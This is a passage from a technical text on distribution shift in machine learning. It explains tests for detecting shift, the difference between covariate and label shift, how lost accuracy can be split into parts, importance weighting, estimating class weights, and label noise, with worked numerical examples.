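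The questions to ask about labels are who or what produced them, under what instructions, and whether they measure what the model is supposed to predict. Another dataset in the same benchmark records how many cycles a jet engine has left before it fails, with every value above 125 entered as 125. This cap may be fine for planning maintenance, but it is a systematic error for anyone who needs the actual number.

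In the running example, checking labels against a reliable source can distinguish world A from world B, which no comparison of inputs can do. Someone who checked 30 rare training examples would find about 18 wrong labels in world B, where the recording fault occurred, and none in world A.

The kind of data gives a rough idea of what to look for. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), input shifts are common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while conditional shifts are common in tabular data, because tables leave out variables that affect the label.

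### Comparing the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain if they came from the same distribution. The difference is easy to detect in the running example, where about 95 of 100 training inputs are common, compared with about 20 of 100 target inputs. Real inputs have many features, which makes differences harder to detect, but there are several ways to handle this.

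For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the largest difference, over all values z, between the share of training inputs at or below z and the share of target inputs at or below z. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, this difference exceeds about 6 percentage points by chance less than 5% of the time. Testing many features separately makes a false alarm more likely, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the threshold for each pixel is then about 0.006%.

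Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the features together. It needs a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = (average similarity within the training inputs) + (average similarity within the target inputs) − 2 × (average similarity between a training input and a target input)

If the distributions are the same, inputs are on average as similar across the two samples as within them, and the result is near zero. To see how large the result could be by chance, the analyst pools all the inputs, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the result for each split.

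A domain classifier is trained to tell training inputs from target inputs. The analyst takes equal numbers of each, labels them by origin, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, and the probability that it classifies 59 or more of 100 held-out inputs correctly is below 5%.

The accuracy also measures the size of the difference. If the accuracy is a, the total probability of the inputs that the classifier assigns to the target is 2a − 1 higher under T than under S. In the running example, the best classifier assigns every rare input to the target and is right 87.5% of the time. This gives 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75, which is the difference between the rare type's 80% share of the target and its 5% share of the training distribution. An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because a better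 classifier might still tell the two apart. The classifier's output probabilities also provide importance weights for retraining.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the small images of CIFAR-10. They altered test images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class, and varied both the strength of the change and the share of images it affected. Some of the tests used raw pixels and others used a compressed version of each image. The most successful method reused a classifier already trained to predict the labels and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of its ten output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method detected the shift:

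| Method | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, label classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate tests did about as well overall as MMD, which surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction is strict. The domain classifier was weak with few images because it has to learn the difference from half of them. Even the best method detected only 14% of small shifts with 100 target images, and 54% with 10,000. It detected 82% and 100% of large shifts. So when a test on 100 inputs finds no shift, that is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

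The label classifier's outputs probably work well because they reduce hundreds of pixels to ten numbers that matter for the task. But a test on them cannot detect a change in something the classifier ignores. In the extreme case of "always 1", the output stays the same while the common type falls from 95% of inputs to 20%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but suspect they are very unlikely when nobody is trying to fool the test. Testing the inputs as well is still worthwhile, because such a case could arise without an adversary if a model has learned to ignore a rare group.

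### Harmless differences and invisible ones

Suppose a test has found a difference in the inputs. If the labelling rule is unchanged, the shift gap is

sum over all inputs x of [T(x) − S(x)] × (model's error rate at x)

A change in the proportions of different inputs doesn't affect a classifier's overall error if its error rate is the same on the inputs that became more common as on those that became rarer. For example, if a classifier that always predicts 1 were wrong on 10% of both groups, its error would stay at 10%.

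Rabanser and colleagues found shifts that their tests detected but that did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and used the opposite angles as the target. The tests also found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had long treated as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the shift was harmless. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that some difference exists, but it does not measure how much that difference affects accuracy.

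To find out whether a shift is harmful, they suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were examples in the sample. It can overstate the harm, because these inputs are the least like the training sample. In world A, "always 1" is wrong on 44% of rare inputs but on 37.2% of the target as a whole.

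A harmful shift can also leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose someone in world B collects a new training sample with the target's mix, 20% common and 80% rare, but uses the same faulty recording system. The inputs match the target exactly, so a domain classifier can do no better than chance. But the recorded labels look just like those in world A's target, so ERM still chooses "always 1", although the split rule would do far better on world B's real target.

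The air-quality data come fairly close to this. Lawal and colleagues trained models to convert sensor readings into carbon monoxide levels using data from before December 2004, then applied them to the following winter. On every input feature, at least 98.4% of the winter values were within the earlier range, so a check for unfamiliar values would have given little warning. But cold weather and sensor ageing had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading corresponded to. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, likewise treats prediction for later periods as mostly a problem of conditional shift.

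### Two explanations for the same observations

When the inputs do differ, a natural next question is whether the cause is covariate shift or label shift. The example of the disease and its symptom showed that unlabelled data may not be enough to tell, and the two-bell-curve example of Garg and colleagues shows how much can depend on the answer. The input is a single number. In training, 90% of examples have label 0, with inputs that follow a bell curve centred at −1, and 10% have label 1, with inputs that follow a bell curve centred at +1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for the training population predicts label 1 for inputs above about 1.10, and is wrong 7.0% of the time. The target inputs are an equal mixture of the two curves.

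Under label shift, half of the target has label 1. Under covariate shift the share is lower, because the label probabilities carried over from training favour label 0, which was nine times as common there. The same rule then has two very different target errors:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target with label 1 | 50% | 26% |
| Share with label 1 among target inputs near 1 | 88% | 45% |
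| Target error of the rule | 27.9% | 13.7% |

Both columns fit the training distribution and the target inputs perfectly. Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong, because both errors would be 15.9% if the training classes were balanced and the cut-off were 0. With the unbalanced classes, an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of shift misestimates the error by 14 percentage points.

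Knowing how the data were generated might be enough to tell label shift from covariate shift. Otherwise, we need labels from the target, though a few may be enough if they are for inputs where label frequencies would differ between the two kinds of shift. For example, of 20 target inputs near 1, about 18 would have label 1 under label shift and about 9 under covariate shift.

### Splitting the loss in accuracy

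Cai and colleagues developed a method for cases where there are enough labelled target examples to measure a model's accuracy but not enough to train a new one. Write r_S(x) for the model's expected loss at input x with labels from S, and r_T(x) for its expected loss there with labels from T. Nobody can estimate r_S where there are no training inputs, or r_T where there are no target inputs. So the method compares the two on an overlap distribution O, which favours inputs that are reasonably common in both:

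O(x) is proportional to S(x)T(x) / [S(x) + T(x)]

The shift gap is then the sum of three terms, where "average over" means the expected value when x comes from the named distribution:

(average of r_S over O − average of r_S over S): familiar but harder inputs became more common

(average of r_T − r_S over O): the labels for the same inputs changed

(average of r_T over T − average of r_T over O): the target has inputs that were rare or absent in training

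The analyst can estimate these terms with a domain classifier. With equal sample sizes, the analyst weights the loss on each training example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and the loss on each target example by the probability that it came from the training sample. Both weighted averages are then taken over O.

In the main case, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point on the second. Most of the loss therefore came from the second term, the change in labels for people who looked alike in the data. Cai and colleagues had created this change deliberately by withholding education from the model. Education affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland.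 When they added it to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

This also shows that the type of shift depends on which variables the data include. The two states had different labelling rules when education was left out, but adding it turned much of that difference into a difference in inputs.

In two other cases, the researchers changed only how many young people the sample contained. When a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, the third term accounted for 17.2 points of lost accuracy and the other terms for almost none. Collecting data on all ages raised the model's accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented but not the only group in the sample, the three terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

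The size of the second term needs some care. For "always 1" in the running example, the calculation gives:

| | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels | Rare or absent inputs | Total gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5.8 | 0 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| World B | 5.8 | 8.0 | 40.5 | 54.3 |

The second term separates the worlds, since it is zero only in world A. But the recording fault adds 28.8 points to the gap, and only 8.0 of them appear under changed labels. The rest appear in the third term, which uses the target's labels and covers many more rare inputs. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary. The second term also can't be used to tell whether the training labels were wrong or the world has changed since, and relabelling the old sample would help only if the labels were wrong.

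Methods that try to remove input differences can change how inputs relate to labels, as an experiment on satellite images shows. Cai and colleagues compared ERM with a method that trains a network to represent training and target images so that a domain classifier cannot tell them apart. The terms were 2.8, 0.0 and 4.6 points for ERM and 0.3, 5.3 and 1.5 for the other method, whose target accuracy was no better. The other method made the representations of training and target images more alike, but similar representations no longer went with the same labels. A two-sample test on those representations would have been misleadingly reassuring.

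Some practitioners use a shortcut. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains a credit model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to a changed relation between borrowers and defaults. The remainder can also reflect errors in the estimated weights and borrowers unlike any in the sample, so it is better treated as an upper limit on what the first two steps failed to explain than as a measurement of conditional shift.

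Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) similarly separates input changes from label changes, then searches for subgroups with a large loss and for the variables that explain it. An expert must first choose how large a subgroup and how large a loss would matter in practice.

### Inputs that the training sample never contained

The decomposition fails if S and T have no inputs in common, and a domain classifier with nearly perfect accuracy is a sign of this. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of conditional shift then fails too, because S(y | x) could be anything at an input that S never produces.

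Their replacement pairs each target input with training inputs so that the total distance between paired inputs is small, and then compares the labels within each pair. This requires labelled examples from both distributions. They prove that the target risk is at most the training risk plus one term for the distance between the inputs and another for the difference between the paired labels. The weights on these two terms depend on how fast the model's output and the loss can change.

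They applied the bound to a contest in which thousands of participants had struggled to predict the heat stability of mutated enzymes from unfamiliar families. When a network trained on 60 families was tested on 120 others, the bound followed its errors fairly closely. Most of the difficulty came from the label term, because similar inputs had different labels in different families.

However, a large label term does not prove that the labelling rule changed. In the alternating-points construction of Ben-David and colleagues, which is a covariate shift, the rule stays the same, but the labels disagree in every pair, so the new measure takes its maximum value. Where the inputs do not overlap, we cannot tell from the data whether the rule changed or the old rule varies sharply between neighbouring points. Random variation in the labels can also inflate the estimate.

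The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues tests models outside the range of their training data. In five of its seven datasets, the target lies entirely beyond that range on one variable. For example, models train on data from concrete up to 28 days old and must predict the strength of older concrete. Models built from decision trees give constant predictions beyond the last value at which they split the data, while the predictions of common neural networks continue in a straight line.

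The models also had to give intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For the 11 methods that always gave an answer, the intervals contained it only 40% to 75% of the time, averaged over all seven datasets. A twelfth method gives no answer when too little of the training data resembles the new input, and it gave none for 98% of the points in the five out-of-range datasets. For the few concrete samples where it did give an answer, its intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

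Being outside the training data is not always a problem, though. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that when inputs have many features, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that no weighted average of training inputs equals them. A check that flags every point outside the hull would therefore flag most ordinary test data.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that accurate prediction far outside the training range is possible for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour in one region determines their behaviour elsewhere. The method requires knowing roughly how far the target inputs extend, but not how they are distributed. It also assumes that the true relation remains holomorphic beyond the training range, which the training sample cannot confirm.

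## Reweighting a sample whose inputs or classes are in the wrong proportions

If every kind of target input occurs in the training sample and only the proportions are wrong, a learner can correct them without collecting new labels. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by its importance weight, and the learner picks the model with the lowest weighted average loss. An example counts many times if its kind is scarce in the sample but common in the target population, and less than once if its kind is overrepresented.

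### From weighted training risk to target risk

Under covariate shift the weight depends only on the input, so w(x) = T(x)/S(x). As before, r_S(x) and r_T(x) are a model's expected loss at input x with labels from S and from T. Then

R(h, T) = sum over x of T(x) × r_T(x)

= sum over x of S(x) × w(x) × r_S(x)

= expected value of w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from S

The step to the second line requires the labelling rule to be the same in training and on the target, so that r_S can replace r_T. It also requires that any input that can occur on the target can occur in training, since otherwise w(x) would divide by zero. Under these two conditions, the weighted average loss of a fixed model on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its target risk.

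If the weights are correct, an average below 1 under S indicates a lack of overlap, because the average equals the share of target inputs that can occur in training. For example, if 30% of target inputs never occur in training, the weights average 0.7. Analysts often rescale weights to average 1, which removes this evidence.

In the original running example, all labels are correct, the rare type has label 1 with probability 0.2, and the only models are "always 1" and "always 0". The common type makes up 95% of training inputs and 20% of target inputs, so its weight is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The rare type's weight is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The weighted training risk of "always 1" is 0.95 × 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.66.

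| Model | Training risk | Weighted training risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 13.5% | 66% | 66% |
| Always 0 | 86.5% | 34% | 34% |

With enough data, weighted minimization therefore switches to "always 0", the better model for the target.

This costs precision. In a sample of 10,000, about 500 rare examples carry 80% of the total weight, so chance variation in those 500 labels matters a great deal. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

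ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.21² + 500 × 16²), or about 780. The 10,000 weighted examples are therefore roughly as informative as 780 labelled examples from the target, which is easily enough to tell 66% from 34%. With only 100 training examples, about five are rare, and weighted minimization still picks "always 1" about one time in five.

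Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace how this formula arose and criticize it. People want the number of direct draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate, and that number depends on what they are estimating. In the running example it is about 970 for the error rate of "always 1" and about 720 for that of the split rule, while the formula gives 780 for both. The formula also uses only the weights in the sample, so a high effective sample size is only weak reassurance, although a low one is a good reason to worry. If 100 training examples included no rare ones, all the weights would be equal and the formula would return 100, its highest possible value, even though the sample had no information about 80% of the target.

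### When weighting is needed

In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when the correction helps for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A model class is well specified if one of its members gives the correct label probabilities at every input.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a well-specified class needs no weights. At any input, a model's expected loss minus that of the correct model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. The correct model is therefore at least as good as any other at every input, regardless of how often each input occurs. As the sample grows, unweighted maximum likelihood approaches the correct model, provided the training inputs are varied enough to identify it.

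The proportions matter when the model class is misspecified. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, follows the stretch of the curve with the most weight.

Both cases appear in the running example if the models predict the probability of label 1. A model that gives every input the same probability is misspecified. Plain maximum likelihood sets that probability to about 0.865, the share of 1s in training, while the weighted version sets it to about 0.34, the share on the target. A model with a separate probability for each type is well specified, and plain maximum likelihood sets these probabilities to about 0.9 and 0.2. Weighting would not change them, because all examples of a type have the same weight, which cancels out of that type's average. Predicting the more likely label for each type then gives the split rule and its 18% target error.

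Shimodaira's result concerned very large samples, and compared plain maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both limits. They prove that for a broad range of well-specified models with finitely many parameters, the excess target loss of plain maximum likelihood is at most of the order

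trace(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under S and T. I_S measures how precisely the training data determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the target. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has a better worst case, even if it uses the target inputs. The result doesn't require bounded weights. Their guarantee for weighted maximum likelihood does require them, but it covers misspecified classes, where they show that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model.

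Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified, which would make weighting mostly unnecessary. This goes further than their theorems. Ignoring constants, their guarantee for logistic regression with d features requires a sample size of about d⁴, or 100 million for 100 features, though they concede that this requirement may be loose. Such a result is hard to apply to a network with more parameters than examples. They also cite work showing that plain ERM is not optimal under covariate shift for kernel regression, a very flexible method. When the weights are unbounded but their average square is finite, the optimal method uses weights and caps the largest ones.

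### Estimating the weights for inputs

The weights in the running example come from known proportions. In practice, the analyst has to estimate T(x)/S(x) from training inputs and unlabelled target inputs. A common way is to train a domain classifier on equal numbers of each. If c(x) is its probability that x came from the target, then

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

For the rare type, c is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 0.94, which gives a weight of 16. Small errors in c change the weight a lot when c is close to 1. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.995 instead of 0.99 raises the weight from 99 to 199.

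Kernel mean matching chooses weights without a classifier, by making the average features of the weighted training inputs match those of the target inputs. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the sample size. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) used a version of it as a baseline in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and could not run it on more than about 8,000 examples.

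Even perfect weights can vary too much to be useful. Suppose that inputs have 20 independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1, and that each feature's mean is 0 in training and 0.5 on the target. Each feature shifts by only half a standard deviation, but the weight is a product of 20 ratios, and its average square is e⁵, or about 148. As a result, 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 67.

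If a linear model is correct in this case, weighting makes the excess loss much larger. By the formula of Ge and colleagues, the shift raises the excess loss of plain maximum likelihood only from on the order of 20/n to 25/n. With weighting, the corresponding large-sample excess loss is about 3,300/n.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces the variance by weighting on fewer features. The algorithm first learns a compact representation of the input from the training labels, then estimates weights for that representation. If only one of the 20 features affects the label, weights based on that feature alone leave an effective sample size of about 7,800. The representation must keep everything that affects the label. If it omits a relevant feature whose distribution has shifted, inputs with the same representation can have different label probabilities in S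 and T, which violates the assumption that the labelling rule is the same in both.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees for unbounded weights as long as the average squared weight is finite. It can be infinite even when training and target inputs follow normal distributions with the same mean. This happens once the target's standard deviation is at least √2 (about 1.41) times that of the training inputs. A narrow training sample is therefore a poor basis for weighting towards a wide target, while weighting a wide sample towards a narrow target causes much less trouble.

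A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the running example with 10,000 examples, this gives:

| Exponent | Weight, common type | Weight, rare type | Effective sample size | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | Always 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 4 | 4,040 | Always 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 9.2 | 1,250 | Always 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 16 | 780 | Always 0 |

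Half-strength weighting loses more than half of the effective sample and still selects the wrong model. The selection switches to the right model at an exponent of about 0.75. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best exponent depends on things the analyst does not know, such as how misspecified the model is and how accurate the weights are. Importance-weighted cross-validation can be used to choose the exponent, scoring each candidate by its fully weighted loss on held-out examples. The paper develops an alternative that averages over several degrees of correction.

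### Estimating the weights for classes

Under label shift the weight depends only on the class and is w(y) = T(y)/S(y). The same identity holds if the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and on the target, and every class on the target also occurs in training. There are usually far fewer classes than possible inputs, so there is much less to estimate, but T(y) cannot be found by counting labels when the target data are unlabelled.

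Lipton and colleagues get around this with a classifier that need not be accurate. Under label shift, a fixed classifier makes the same mistakes on each class in S and in T, so any change in how often it predicts each class must come from the class proportions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on half of the training sample.
2. On the other half, record the share of examples with each combination of predicted and true class (the confusion matrix).
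3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs and record how often it predicts each class.
4. Solve for the class weights that reconcile the two.
5. Retrain with those weights.

Take the disease whose symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, with a study sample that is half sick and a target population in which 10.7% have the symptom. The classifier predicts "sick" if the symptom is present. In the study, 40% of people are sick with a prediction of sick, 5% are healthy with a prediction of sick, 10% are sick with a prediction of healthy, and 45% are healthy with a prediction of healthy. The weights must therefore satisfy

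0.40 × w(sick) + 0.05 × w(healthy) = 0.107

0.10 × w(sick) + 0.45 × w(healthy) = 0.893

The solution is w(sick) = 0.02 and w(healthy) = 1.98. Multiplying each weight by the class's 50% share of the study gives the target population's shares, 1% sick and 99% healthy.

The equations have no unique solution if the classifier predicts "sick" equally often for both classes, and their solution is very sensitive to errors if the two rates are close. Estimating the share of sick people multiplies any error in the target's symptom rate by 1/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 1.4. If the symptom appeared in 15% of sick people instead of 80%, the factor would be 20.

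Rare classes are a problem even with a good classifier. In about 22% of samples of 1,000 people from this target, fewer than 100 people would have the symptom, and the estimated weight for sick people would then be negative. A negative weight would reward the learner for misclassifying sick people, so Lipton and colleagues replace it with zero, and retraining then ignores all examples of sick people. It would be better to know how uncertain the weights are, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) constructs confidence regions for them from the random variation in each entry of the confusion matrix and in the target predictions.

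The main alternative is a maximum likelihood method. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) ranks it alongside the confusion matrix approach as the state of the art for correcting a model after training. The method averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over the target inputs to estimate the class proportions, adjusts the probabilities to fit those proportions, and repeats both steps. In the disease example, the estimated share of sick people goes from 50% to 26%, then to 14%, and approaches 1%. The method requires reasonably accurate predicted probabilities, which later papers rarely mention.

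If a model's probabilities are accurate for the training population, we can correct them for the target without retraining by multiplying the model's odds of disease by w(sick)/w(healthy). In the study, the odds of disease given the symptom are 8 to 1. Multiplying by 0.02/1.98 gives about 0.08 to 1, a probability of about 7%.

This reweighting assumes that the shift is a label shift. With these weights, minimizing the 0–1 loss gives the rule "always healthy". Under label shift, that rule is wrong for 1% of the target, compared with 10.1% for the uncorrected symptom rule. If the shift is really a covariate shift, 26% of the target is sick, so "always healthy" is wrong for 26% of the target, compared with 17.4% for the symptom rule.

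Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by testing whether the weighted training inputs match the target inputs. This can expose some violations when inputs have many features, but it can't here because the only input is one yes-or-no symptom, and the weights are calculated to make its frequency match the target's.

People also weight classes because a classifier trained on rare events such as fraud almost never predicts them. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, treat this as label shift towards a target with equally common classes. They compare random oversampling, which repeats existing rare-class examples and so acts much like weighting, with SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples by perturbing existing ones. Their error bound for SMOTE has an extra term of the order of m^(−1/d), where m is the number of rare-class examples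 and d the number of features. With 1,000 such examples, m^(−1/d) is about 0.03 for two features and 0.71 for twenty. Because of this extra term, they expect random oversampling to do better in most cases.

Balancing the classes improves accuracy on a balanced population. If fraud is as rare in the target population as in the training sample, balancing normally raises the overall error rate there, so it is justified only if a missed fraud does more harm than a false alarm.

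### Networks that fit every training example

Weighting changes which errors a model makes when it cannot avoid them all. A large neural network can often fit its training sample without any errors, so weighting may not have this effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what the weights do in that case by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other.

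Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network predicted each class, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. A language model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases showed the same pattern, though its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, and fine-tuning usually lasts only three or four.

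The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. They ran this test because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, so the correct answers might not depend on the proportions, which would leave the weights nothing to correct. They also trained on samples with too few images of one class. The imbalance clearly affected the predictions, and the weights failed to compensate for it.

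Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained these findings theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. The simplest case is a linear classifier that can separate the two classes. With the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 16 is equivalent to including it 16 times. The copies all lie at the same point, so the widest-margin boundary stays the same.

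For an example on the correct side of the boundary at a large margin z, cross-entropy is approximately e^(−z). Multiplying this loss by 16 gives e^(−(z − 2.8)), as if the margin were 2.8 units smaller. Training keeps increasing the margins, so the fixed offset from the weight matters less and less.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, conclude that this kind of loss causes the problem, not large models as such. They propose losses that fall more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. Multiplying 1/z by 16 is the same as dividing the margin by 16, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. In a linear model of label shift with many more features than examples, they prove that the widest-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8, while their loss can bring the error close to zero. Their proof uses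 the cube of the ordinary weights, so a class with a tenth as many examples as the other gets a weight of 1,000. In experiments, neural networks trained with their loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

Other remedies keep the usual loss. One is to stop training early, which works because weights affect the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183, whereas with weights it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

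Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, restores some of the effect of reweighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. Discarding examples from the overrepresented class also works, but it loses data. Another option is to retrain only the last layer, which may have fewer parameters than there are examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the example weights when only the last layer is retrained.

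With early stopping or a penalty, the strength of the correction depends on a setting unrelated to the shift. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that setting in a principled way. Importance-weighted validation is a partial answer. The analyst chooses the stopping point or penalty with the lowest weighted loss on held-out examples. Because the network has not fitted these examples, the weights keep their full effect on the loss. This works only if the weights are accurate and the labelling rule is unchanged.

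### Identical data, opposite results

Examples 7 and 8 in Ben-David and colleagues' paper show how much depends on the labelling rule. Both use the line from the earlier discussion of Theorem 1, where the training label is 1 on the first 97%, 0 on the next 2% and 1 on the last 1%, and all target inputs lie in that last 1%. This time the training inputs cover the whole line evenly, including the last 1%.

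As before, plain ERM picks the threshold at 0.97, which predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting gives a weight of 100 to training examples in the last 1% and zero to all others. Every example with nonzero weight has label 1, so weighted minimization picks the classifier that always predicts 1.

The examples differ only in the target's labels, which the learner never sees. In Example 7 every target input has label 1, and in Example 8 every target input has label 0:

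| | Target error, plain ERM | Target error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Example 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Example 8 | 0% | 100% |

Example 8 breaks the covariate shift assumption. Inputs in the last 1% have label 1 in training and label 0 on the target, so the labelling rule has changed and the identity behind weighting does not apply. A learner who knows that the labelling rule is unchanged can rule out Example 8. But the training data and the target inputs are the same in both examples, so neither the weights nor any test on these data can distinguish the two examples. In the paper's Theorem 1, both cases satisfy covariate shift, but only because S and T have no inputs in common, which breaks the overlap condition.

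Worlds A and B contain a milder version of the same problem. In both, 56% of rare training examples have a recorded label of 1, and the model may treat the types separately. The weighted training risk is 37.2% for "always 1" and 46.8% for the split rule, so weighting favours "always 1" and estimates its target error at 37.2%. This is correct in world A. In world B, where the recording fault flipped many of the rare labels, the true target error is 66% for "always 1" and 18% for the split rule. Weighting gives each faulty rare label 76 times the influence of a common label, so anyone who plans to weight a sample should first check the labels of the examples with the largest weights.

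## Deciding what to do about wrong labels

World B's recording fault did so much harm because it flipped more than half the labels for one type of input. The same number of wrong labels spread evenly over the sample would hardly have mattered. So before deciding how to handle wrong labels, an analyst needs some idea of which inputs have them.

### Errors that fall evenly

Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability r, whatever the input and the correct label. Take a two-class model with error rate R on correct labels (its clean risk). It disagrees with the recorded label if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and the label has flipped. Its error rate on the recorded labels is therefore

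noisy risk = (1 − r)R + r(1 − R) = r + (1 − 2r)R

If r is below 1/2, the noisy risk rises with the clean risk, so the model in H with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk, however limited H is. With r = 0.3, for example, models with clean error rates of 10% and 20% have noisy error rates of 34% and 38%. Anyone who knows r can also invert the formula to recover the clean error rate from the error rate on held-out data with noisy labels.

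Label noise at rate r multiplies the difference between two models' measured error rates by 1 − 2r, so telling the models apart takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. That is about 6 times as many at r = 0.3 and 100 times as many at r = 0.45.

All this is for the 0–1 loss, which is hard to minimize directly. Training normally uses a convex substitute such as cross-entropy. For any loss, the expected loss on an example with a noisy label is

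(1 − 2r) × (loss on the correct label) + r × (loss if the label were 1 + loss if it were 0)

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves that symmetric noise leaves the best model unchanged if the sum in the second bracket is constant. For the 0–1 loss, the sum is always 1. The sigmoid and ramp losses, which approximate the 0–1 loss, also meet the condition, but none of the standard convex losses do. With cross-entropy, the sum grows as the model becomes more confident, so noise penalizes confident predictions even when they are right.

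A model that can set its prediction separately for each input can adjust to wrong labels by becoming less confident, without changing any answers, but a more limited model may have to give up some correct answers. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that linear models trained with convex losses can perform close to random guessing under symmetric noise.

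In a small example of this, each input is a pair of numbers, and the model predicts 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. A quarter of the inputs are at (20, 0), a quarter at (1, 5) and half at (1, −1), all with correct label 1. Each of these shares includes the point's mirror image, which has both signs reversed and the opposite label. Any rule with w₁ positive and w₂ = 0 is always right, and minimizing cross-entropy on clean labels also gives a rule that makes no errors.

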